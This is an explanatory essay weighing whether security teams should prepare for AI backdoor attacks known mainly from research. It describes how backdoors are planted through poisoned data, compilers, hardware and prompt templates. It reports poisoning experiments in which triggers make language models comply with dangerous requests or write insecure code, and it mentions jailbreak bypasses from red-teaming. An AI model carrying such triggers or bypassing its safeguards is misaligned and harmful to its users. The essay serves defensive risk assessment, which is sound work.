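# Should security teams prepare for AI backdoor techniques seen only in research?

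## What a research-only backdoor is, and what attention to it means

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input or condition the planter chose. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers published the first backdoors in neural networks in 2017 and have since found many more ways to plant them, most of which have no confirmed malicious use.

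Security teams have limited budgets and many known attacks to handle, and people disagree about whether they should spend anything on attacks that only researchers have carried out. Some of the disagreement is about words. Two people can agree on the facts and still disagree because one takes "backdoor" to mean a poisoned model and the other a virus in a download, or because one takes "preparing" to mean reading papers and the other hiring a team.

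### The sticker on the stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an example that later work often returns to. They started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of its training images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the signs, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together. Training adjusts a network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels. The network therefore learned to classify ordinary signs and also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. They did not add any program code or change the arrangement of the network's layers.

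The doctored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

Those percentages are the two standard measures in the field. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor does what the attacker intended. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, add that the test of attack success should leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, since a model that labels a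 speed-limit sign correctly hasn't shown that the backdoor works. An attacker needs both figures to be high, because a customer will reject a model that does badly on clean data.

Averages can hide some damage, though. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. A customer who compared each class's accuracy with that of a network without the backdoor might have noticed the drop, but would have had little reason to suspect sabotage.

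Neither measure shows how much data the attacker had to poison or how strong the trigger had to be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) describe a trade-off between the share of training examples poisoned, π, and the strength of the trigger, α, which governs how visible it is. An attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a stronger trigger for the same success rate. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the required α scales as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the exponent is −1/4 and the same reduction requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Clean accuracy changes only by a term of order π², which is negligible when π is small.

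The derivation covers a single artificial neuron that sorts data into two classes, and the supporting experiments use small image datasets, so the exponents may not carry over to large language models. The direction of the result still matters because an auditor who relies on the older estimate will look for a more conspicuous trigger than the attacker needs.

### Where a backdoor gets in

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, a customer outsources training to the attacker, who can alter the data, the settings or the weights before returning the finished network. Guo and colleagues call this full control. Under partial control, the attacker can reach only some of the process, for instance by slipping images into a data set that somebody else will label.

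A backdoor can enter in four places:

- Training data: the attacker adds or alters examples, and the victim trains on them (data poisoning).
- The training process: a contractor or insider tampers with the labels, the settings or the objective of the training itself.
- The released weights or architecture: the attacker edits a finished model, or adds a component to its structure, and passes it on.
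- The software or hardware that runs the model: the attacker leaves the published model alone and tampers with a compiler, a supporting library or a chip.

The places overlap in practice. The yellow-square attacker had full control of training and used little of it beyond poisoned data.

Attacks through the software around a model are the least familiar. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generators that corrupts the source of random numbers and leaves the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, covers ImpNet, in which a compromised compiler inserts the trigger detector while converting the model into runnable form. Inspecting the model before that conversion therefore can't reveal the backdoor.

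Hardware can also serve as a backdoor's trigger. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the attacker plants the backdoor in the model, without tampering with the chip, and exploits tiny numerical differences between devices so that the backdoor activates only on selected hardware.

### A poisoned model and a malicious file

A weight backdoor is stored entirely in a model's learned parameters. It does harm when an input contains the trigger and the model gives the answer the attacker chose. The file has no malicious program in it, and loading it does no harm.

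A malicious model file runs harmful code when someone loads it. This is possible because some file formats can store program instructions alongside the model's weights. MITRE ATLAS (2026), the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives pickle files, a common Python format, as an example. As with other malware, the code gives the attacker access to the victim's computer, regardless of how the model answers. Attackers have used such files in real incidents.

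People have confused model backdoors with malware from the start. *Boffins bust AI with corrupted training data*, The Register's 2017 report on the stop-sign work, joked in its subheading about a machine "becoming malware". Catalogues of attack techniques add to the confusion. MITRE D3FEND, a companion resource to MITRE ATLAS, defines *Manipulate AI Model* to include changed weights, changed architecture and malware that runs when the model loads. ATLAS grades that heading "Realized", MITRE's term for use by real attackers, but only one of the four techniques under it, embedded malware, has that grade. A reader who looks only at the heading will think attackers have been caught poisoning weights.

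Scanner totals can be misread in the same way. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined about 4.47 million model versions in its first six months and flagged about 352,000 suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A flag is a reason to inspect a file but does not establish malice, and the total is not a count of triggers hidden in weights.

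An attacker can also tamper with a language model without changing its weights or exploiting a software flaw. The model's file often includes a template that assembles the text the model receives, and an attacker can edit the template to insert hidden instructions. MITRE ATLAS added a separate entry for this technique in July 2026. To the user, this tampering would look much like a weight backdoor, but a defender who checked only the weights would miss it.

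### Grades of evidence

Researchers can prove that an attack works even if nobody uses it, and the evidence comes in four grades. The weakest is a laboratory result, where researchers attack their own model on their own machines. A demonstration on a live platform is stronger evidence, although the intent is not hostile. In 2023, for example, the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to return a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, to show how exposed the supply chain was.

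Attempted malicious use means that someone has aimed the attack at a victim who did not agree to a test, whether or not it worked. Confirmed harm means that investigators can tie a loss to the attack. A technique is research-only if the only evidence of it is laboratory results and live demonstrations. It is in the wild once there has been an attempted malicious use.

MITRE ATLAS uses a coarser scale. Its *Updates* (2025) define "Feasible" as shown to work in a research setting, "Demonstrated" as effective in a red-team exercise (an attack staged with permission) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by a threat actor in a real-world incident. "Realized" can therefore cover both an unsuccessful attempt and a costly breach. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say the catalogue's new filter for these grades helps users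 prioritise between emerging and mature threats. The July 2026 edition grades the relevant techniques as follows.

| Technique in ATLAS | Grade | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in a model file | Realized | Harmful code packaged with the model |
| Training data poisoning | Realized | Targeted errors, bias, degraded performance or backdoors |
| Compromise of AI software | Realized | Tampered or fake packages and their dependencies |
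| Changed weights | Demonstrated | Direct edits, poisoned training or further fine-tuning |
| Changed architecture | Demonstrated | Added or removed layers, or an injected network |
| Altered prompt template | Demonstrated | Hidden instructions bundled with the model |
| Compromise of hardware | Feasible | Disruption or manipulation of the hardware supply chain |

The entry for training data covers both attacks that degrade or skew a model and attacks that plant a trigger, so its "Realized" label does not show that anyone has used poisoned data to install a backdoor in a real victim's model.

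The evidence behind the entry for changed weights is weaker than the label "Demonstrated" might suggest. PromptRiskDB's *Poison AI Model*, a third-party copy of the entry, lists three cases and marks each as an exercise. One is the Mithril upload, the only case that altered what a model had learned. In another, the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 exposed stores of software images, about 70% of them open to changes by outsiders. In the third, a researcher impersonated companies on Hugging Face and showed he could put malware into a model.

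Catalogues are also selective. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, which is too short and broad to name every variant in the research literature. MITRE ATLAS likewise groups many variants under general techniques. Whether a catalogue lists an attack is weak evidence of whether the attack is harmless or whether criminals use it.

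### What a defender can do, and which defender

Attention to these attacks can mean four things, which take very different amounts of work. The one that takes the least is following the literature, where someone reads the main results and knows which of the firm's assumptions they undermine. This requires a little staff time and no changes to the firm's systems.

General supply-chain hygiene takes more resources. It means recording where the firm's models, data and software came from, downloading from official sources, checking signatures and refusing file formats that can run code. Much of this is worth doing to guard against ordinary malware, regardless of the risk from backdoors. Code signing, one of the mitigations that PromptRiskDB lists, guarantees that nobody has altered a model since it was signed, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already there. A signature on the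 weights alone would also not expose the attack in *DiffusionHijack*.

Scanning requires extra tools, computing time and people to investigate alarms. Some scanners search a file for harmful code, while others probe the model for behaviour that a trigger might activate. A clean file scan is weak evidence that the model's weights contain no backdoor. Probing has limits too, as Guo and colleagues caution that each defence targets a specific class of attack and usually works well only under a specific threat model.

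The most expensive level of attention is dedicated staff and testing. Specialists plant backdoors in the organisation's own models to test whether its checks catch them, and they audit the data and the training runs. This is an ongoing cost in salaries and computing, and it takes skilled people away from dealing with attacks that are already happening.

How much of this a defender can do depends on its access to the model. A firm that uses a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's computers, does not have the weights and so cannot scan them. It can question its provider, monitor the outputs and restrict what those outputs can trigger, but it has to rely on what the provider says about the model itself.

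A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning that it trains the downloaded weights further on its own data, has more ways to check the model. It can examine the file and test the model before use. But it did not see the original training, and its own training may not remove a backdoor that someone else inserted. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network derived from one without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network.

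The researchers then amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger twentyfold before handing over the network. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images, and also dropped on clean ones, to 68.3%. The surviving backdoor caused errors but, unlike the original, did not steer the network to one chosen answer. The Swedish user had left the earlier layers unchanged, and more thorough retraining might have produced a different result.

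A frontier laboratory trains some of the most capable general-purpose models. It can inspect the training process and search the data for poisoned examples before training begins, which the other two defenders cannot do, and it can afford specialists. It also has more routes of attack to guard against: data from strangers, employees with access to training runs, and a long software and hardware supply chain.

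## The case for waiting until attacks are seen

A security team can accept every laboratory result on backdoors and still decide to wait. It would follow the research and manage its downloads carefully, but spend nothing on backdoor scanners or specialists until someone reports a real attack. The first argument for waiting is that attackers also have limited time and money, so someone who can steal passwords with a fake login page has little reason to learn how to poison a training set.

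### Attackers take the cheap route

The title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, became a slogan for this view. Many academic attacks depend on calculating a gradient to find the small changes to an input that would most change a model's answer. The researchers, who come from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, argue that criminals rarely do this.

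Their main evidence comes from a commercial phishing detector, which checks screenshots of web pages for signs that a page imitates a company's site to steal passwords and passes doubtful pages to human analysts. For the 40 sites that phishers imitated most in July 2022, the researchers started with 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain that month. Two of them looked through about 4,600 to find 100 that someone might have deliberately altered to confuse the detector. The pages they discarded were merely unfamiliar to it, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

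The 100 pages used crude tricks, often several at once, and none of the tricks required computing gradients. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, and the logo was blurry on 23 and cropped on 20. Some pages left the name out. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades against software that reads text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how someone made a page without asking them. The sample is also limited to pages that left the detector unsure, so a page good enough to get a confident "safe" would never have reached the analysts.

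Every attack in the study is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input and leaves the model alone. The sample leaves out confident wrong answers, so it would have missed a backdoor in the detector, which would have produced that kind of answer for a page carrying the trigger. The study is good evidence of how criminals choose their methods, but it can't be used to estimate how many backdoors exist.

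One reason to expect attackers to keep preferring crude methods is that a model is usually one part of a larger system, and they have to get past the other parts too. Facebook, for example, checks whether a script or a person is behind an action, then whether the account is genuine, then whether it behaves like an ordinary user's. It relies on its nudity and hate speech classifiers, the models researchers like to attack, only after those checks. A spammer with a perfect backdoor in one of those classifiers would still need an account that passes the earlier checks.

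Attacks also take skilled labour, which is expensive and which research papers tend to leave out when they measure an attack's difficulty. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which entrants disguised ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had sent to the detectors. The winners needed 320 and the third-placed entrant 608, so by that measure the winning attack took about half the effort. But the third-placed entrant was one person who finished by day 12, while the winning team had two people and finished on day 42, although that date overstates their work because they spent some of the time watching their rivals. A backdoor paper that reports how few training examples the attacker had to alter may similarly understate the labour involved.

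*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experience at Microsoft. By October 2024 the company's AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations, and basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers overlaid them on a picture. In another operation, testers used manually written prompts to discover a product's internal functions, get it to generate a script that ran them, and extract private user data. The team recommends prioritizing simple techniques because real adversaries are more likely to try them.

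This adds little evidence about criminals. The Microsoft team was attacking its own company's products, and it relies on the phishing study for how real attackers behave. Both operations also began with a finished product, whereas someone planting a backdoor acts earlier, while the model is in training or on its way to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues do report that hand-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules, circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of characters that gradient methods produce, although researchers have given those strings a great deal of attention. People who want to misuse a model seem to prefer something they can copy and paste.

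### Attacks that work and still lose money

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, and most come to no apparent harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* by looking at the attacker's average return. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack that works in a demonstration can therefore still lose money when criminals try it at scale.

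Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, turns the point into a condition. An attack for money makes sense only if

E[G] − C > 0,

where E[G] is the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, and C is the average cost of an attempt. The cost includes finding the victim and turning access into cash, which is often the hard part. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer, for instance, so a thief with a stolen password still has to recruit someone to receive the money and send it on before the bank notices.

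Some attacks meet the condition through scale. Sending a phishing email to twice as many people costs almost nothing extra. An attacker who has to work on each victim separately must choose victims well, and Herley shows how demanding this is. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worth the effort, and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker then has to find an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Without such a sign, the attacker misses most of the worthwhile targets, even if their defences are weak.

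Herley was writing about ordinary cybercrime, but his argument suggests that planting a weight backdoor may not be worth a criminal's effort. Uploading a poisoned model to a public hub takes little effort, and many people may download it. The attacker must then learn who is using it and for what purpose, get an input with the trigger to the model, and profit from the wrong answer. If the model only sorts holiday photographs, there is nothing worth stealing. A malicious model file avoids most of these steps because it benefits the attacker as soon as someone loads it, whatever the model is for, so a criminal would normally choose it over a weight backdoor.

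Herley notes that the condition applies to attackers who want money. A spy or a saboteur may not need to make a profit. The condition also offers less protection to conspicuous targets. In his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that attackers who put effort into each victim need value to be visible and highly concentrated in a few people. That description fits a bank's fraud detector better than the average company's chatbot. C can also fall, so an attack that loses money today may later become profitable.

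### How many firms an attacker could reach

Some firms are hard to attack because outsiders lack the access they would need. To plant a backdoor through training data and use it, an attacker must reach the training set and later send the trigger to the running model. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, excluding those who only used services such as ChatGPT. The survey ran from April to July 2023. Of the respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and only 4.7% allowed outsiders to access both the data and the model.

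Research papers have also tended to assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues cited an earlier review of 32 backdoor papers, 20 of which altered between 10% and 30% of the training set. They compared that range with the share of training data that respondents took from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents fell within the range. Firms tended to use either a lot of public data or none.

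This mismatch is less reassuring than it looks. A firm that takes 80% of its data from public sources is outside the 10–30% range but is still exposed to an attack that needs 10% of the data. The attacks in the other 12 papers used less than 10%. The trade-off between the number of altered examples and the strength of the trigger also implies that an attacker who can alter only a few examples can compensate with a stronger trigger.

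Respondents who reported "no access" were asked only whether outsiders could reach the finished training set. Of these respondents, 47.1% used no public data, but about 42% used at least some (adding up the bands that Grosse and colleagues report), and 17.4% got more than half of their data from public sources. Somebody could alter that material where it is published, before the firm collects it. Nobody knows how many such changes a firm's quality checks would catch.

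The finding that most weakens the case for waiting is that 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned a third-party model, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model before a firm downloads it doesn't need to touch the firm's data, and fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place, as it partly did when Gu and colleagues retrained their traffic-sign network. The 4.7% figure therefore measures exposure by one route, not the share of firms that a backdoor could affect.

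Grosse and colleagues don't recommend waiting. They conclude that the attacks they examined, including backdoors, are all possible in practice and that firms need defences against them. They also warn that respondents could report only the ways into their systems that they knew about. But they suggest that so few incidents may have come to light partly because few systems are exposed. A defender could reasonably take some comfort from that, since attackers have less opportunity if most firms offer no way in through their data.

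### What else the money would buy

The most persuasive argument for waiting is that looking for backdoors takes analysts away from other work, which for most security teams means dealing with attacks already under way. This argument holds even if backdoors aren't difficult. Economists call the value of the forgone work the opportunity cost.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a 2022 Twitter discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that plenty of more common attacks already get past detection, so "why prioritize this one?" He was talking about adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a model, but the question applies at least as strongly to spending on backdoors. Berlin added that the expensive part for a criminal business is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark to give them away,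 not working out the mathematics.

Herley argues that nobody can defend against everything, so every defender neglects some attacks, and a defender without a method will neglect them haphazardly. Attacks with clear evidence of success should therefore come before attacks without it. The best ones to neglect are those that take work for each victim, have few worthwhile targets, and are hard to turn into money.

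Herley concedes that his rule is partly retrospective and will produce errors, since somebody has to be the first victim. He finds this tolerable for the attacks he had in mind, because those that take work for each victim spread slowly, and those that spread with little effort are conspicuous. He would have everyone defend against the second kind. A backdoor in a popular open-weight model fits neither description. It could reach a great many users with little effort, and few of them have a way to notice it. Herley's rule works best when successful attacks leave evidence, so it gives poor guidance for an attack that can spread quietly.

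Apruzzese and colleagues propose a fuller procedure. The defender estimates the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attacker's potential gain against the attack's cost, combines that likelihood with the damage to get a risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a defence. The advice is sensible, but there is no record from which to estimate the likelihood of an attack that nobody has seen, and the research literature often doesn't help. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention economics and only 20% included experiments on a real system.

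### The break-even sum

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, try to quantify the trade-off. They examine robust models, which are trained so that an attacker can't easily push them into a wrong answer. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In a 2020 survey they cite, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to this work.

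The model has five quantities. A is the accuracy of the ordinary model, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. The share of predictions that are attacks is p. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The sum assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its expected cost per prediction is

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p.

The robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as it gets any other input wrong, so its expected cost is

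c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling the terms they share leaves the break-even condition:

c_a·p·(A − z) = c_n·(1 − p)·z.

The left side is the harm robustness prevents on attacked inputs, and the right side is the harm it causes on ordinary ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to z = A·p. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its predictions. The robust version is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.95 of a percentage point, which means it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Since robust models often lose more accuracy than that, most companies should keep the ordinary model.

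The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back. A fraudster who tricks the model into approving one will have moved the money abroad, and the loss can be greater by orders of magnitude. The same condition gives very different answers as the costs change:

| Share of predictions attacked | Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Accuracy the robust model needs |
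|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 94.05% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 94.99% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94.06% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 86.36% |

As long as attacks are rare, p and c_a affect the break-even point mainly through their product, the expected loss. An attack that is 100 times rarer but 100 times more damaging therefore leaves the break-even point almost unchanged. To dismiss an attack because it is rare, a defender has to show that it is rare enough given the damage it would do.

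The cost of robust training strengthens the case for waiting. If D is the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions the model will make, and all errors cost the same, robust training is worthwhile only if an error costs more than D/(A·p − z). (The equation that Raff and colleagues print just before this result has a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the result is right.) In their example, a robust model that lost half a percentage point of accuracy would be worth training only if each error cost more than about 222 times D. If it lost 0.95 of a percentage point or more, it would not be worth having even if the training were free.

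### Is poisoning unrealistic?

Raff and colleagues built this model for evasion attacks, then used its terms to grade other attacks. They count backdoors planted through training data as a form of poisoning. They call poisoning "Unrealistic" for an attacker with little or partial knowledge of the system and "Impractical" for one with full knowledge. In each case they put p near zero, rate the loss from a successful attack as large, and conclude that the expected loss is about zero.

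That conclusion doesn't follow without estimates of p and the loss, because a tiny number multiplied by a large one can come out as almost anything, as the table shows. The values in their grid are "inferred by the scenario and our judgment", and for poisoning, little other evidence supports them. They looked for real cases and found no examples of poisoning by an attacker with partial or little knowledge. They file two cases under poisoning by a fully informed attacker, but nobody altered any training data in either. One is a printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition, and the other is a company that left its training data exposed online.

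They base the low estimate partly on careful evaluations, which they say have often found poisoning ineffective. But the one they cite tests whether people can defeat facial recognition by doctoring photographs of themselves, which is a different problem from planting a trigger. Their better argument is that an attacker who can change a lot of a company's data could do something easier with the same access. Similarly, they say, an intruder who can doctor a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer could just change the patient's record. This argument is persuasive when the attacker is already inside the company, but less so when the attacker poisons a public data set or model and may have no other access to the victim.

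The share of predictions attacked is also an odd measure for a backdoor. A phisher has to beat the detector every day, so his attacks are a steady fraction of its traffic, but someone with a backdoor might use it only once, when it mattered. That would make p tiny and c_a enormous, and a wrong guess about either can then move the answer across the break-even point.

The grid also assumes that the defender uses robust training, which means a large z and a large D. Protection against poisoning is very likely not worth that much, but a firm has less burdensome options, and Raff and colleagues themselves propose one of the best. When a labeller finishes with an example, the firm can use a cryptographic key to sign the data and label together. If anybody later changes either one, the signature no longer matches. An attacker then has to alter the data before labelling, in a way that still works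 when the label is correct, or get hired as a labeller and produce enough bad labels without anyone noticing. Either way, the attacker can affect only new data, and the firm can go back to an earlier version that it trusts. Giving each example to several labellers makes the second attack harder.

Signing data doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, so z is zero, and signing is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of managing the keys. A defender who thinks backdoors are very unlikely could still decide to do it, especially as it would also expose accidental corruption of the data. But as with a signed model, someone may have tampered with the data before it was signed. Signing data also doesn't help a firm whose backdoor arrived in somebody else's model.

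On this reasoning, most firms can skip robust training and fix the system around the model instead. In one case that Raff and colleagues examined, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face check, and took $77 million through false invoices. A better face model might have helped, but the recommended remedy was to register people in person and give them a cryptographic key.

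Raff and colleagues list exceptions: governments and their suppliers, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. For the last group, they call it a realistic threat that an intruder would tamper with a model to reach customers further down the chain. They don't expect everyone else to be able to wait forever, because as a company repairs its ordinary weaknesses, an attack on the model will eventually be the easiest one left. They argue that robustness should be on the company's long-term plan before then.

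## The case for preparing before attacks are seen

If attackers will turn to models once a company has fixed the weaknesses that are easier to exploit, the company needs to know how close that point is. People who favour early preparation say that past incidents are a poor guide, because attackers change methods when a new one gets cheaper or an old one stops working, and the record of incidents comes from before the change.

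Herley's condition for a profitable attack, E[G] − C > 0, helps explain this. A criminal with several profitable attacks available will pick the one with the largest difference between expected gain and cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a malicious model file earns $30 per attempt after costs and a weight backdoor earns $10. Every incident on record will involve a malicious file. The same would be true if the backdoor earned $29, so a defender can't tell from the record whether the gap is wide or narrow. If model hubs then get better at catching malicious files, and the return on them falls to $5, criminals will switch to backdoors even though backdoors are no more profitable than before.

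Defenders already scan for malicious files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as part of the first line of defence, and the company offers it for prominent models on its own platform. These scans do not detect backdoors in a model's weights. With other technologies, attackers have turned to techniques first shown in research, though they have also ignored many academic attacks.

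This argument alone doesn't justify preparing for backdoors, because it applies to every attack that nobody has seen, and no defender can prepare for all of them. It also needs evidence that the gap is closing for backdoors in particular. An attacker needs resources to build the backdoor, get it into a system that matters, and turn it into money or some other gain. Most of the published evidence is about the resources needed to build it.

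### Sixty dollars' worth of expired domains

Papers on poisoning used to begin with the assumption that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this in practice.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, so the pictures can change even if the list doesn't. If the owner of a domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% (roughly 40,000) of the about 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M.

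To test whether so small a share could matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy and trained an image-recognition model on the result. They chose images whose existing captions suited the attack, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent over 90% of the time. Both tests targeted single pictures, so neither produced a backdoor with a reusable trigger, but an attacker planting one would get into the data the same way.

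People were also still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and served error messages instead of pictures. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site, and outsiders can predict when a snapshot will reach a given article. If an attacker edits the article just before then, the edit stays in the snapshot permanently.

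None of this takes rare skills. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware, steal data and take over email accounts, so they know how to do the most practical step in the attack.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the attack is worth carrying out. The $60 buys a place in a dataset, but the attacker can't choose who downloads the pictures, and may never learn what those people trained or whether anyone used the model for something valuable. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had tried the attack on two of the datasets and found none. Their work does rule out one reassuring explanation for this, that outsiders have no way to tamper with the data.

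### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text. If so, poisoning would get harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text, and frontier models would be the safest.

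The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, so that a model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this harmless behavior because they could measure it without further training.

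The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

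Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. This time the trigger made the model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack success rate still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This weakens any reassurance firms might take from Grosse and colleagues' survey, which judged firms' exposure by percentages of their training data.

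The experiments leave out much of what a real attacker would face. Souly and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and no backdoor as complicated as one that makes a model take harmful actions in particular circumstances. They did not put the models through realistic safety training, and earlier findings conflict on whether a backdoor would survive it. When they kept training one model on clean text, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German slowly weakened. They say they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

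An attacker can easily write 250 documents, but must then get them past a developer's filters and wait for the model to be released. A backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish on demand would also earn the attacker very little. Getting text into the training data may be easier than it sounds, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would come to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set, which is far more than 250 documents. But nobody has shown that a useful backdoor planted this way would still work in a finished commercial model.

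An attack's success also depends on which poisoned documents the attacker uses, not only on how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which examples they used. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

An attacker can't find the best set of nine examples by trying every one, because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine from 900 and each test means fine-tuning a model. Picking the nine that look strongest individually isn't enough either, because some duplicate one another's effect and others work only in combination. Muhamed and colleagues trained a small model to predict how well a whole set would work. They used it to rank millions of sets, tested only the most promising, and fed the results back into the predictor.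 After a few hundred fine-tuning runs, their method beat the strongest existing selection method in the comparison by an average of 30 percentage points.

This adds to an attacker's costs. Each run combines the poisoned examples with the victim's clean data, so the attacker needs computing power and either that data or a good substitute. Using small runs lowers the expense, because a predictor trained on them also worked for full-sized ones. The result may matter more to defenders, since a firm that tests its own resistance with randomly chosen examples could measure 3% and conclude that it was safe.

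### Backdoors built in an hour

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, altered an open-weight model to write insecure code. According to Digital Trends, she needed ten poisoned examples, less than $100 and about an hour, and found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as saying "I did a proper backdoor". Neither outlet identifies a trigger, so it is unclear whether the model wrote insecure code only in response to one.

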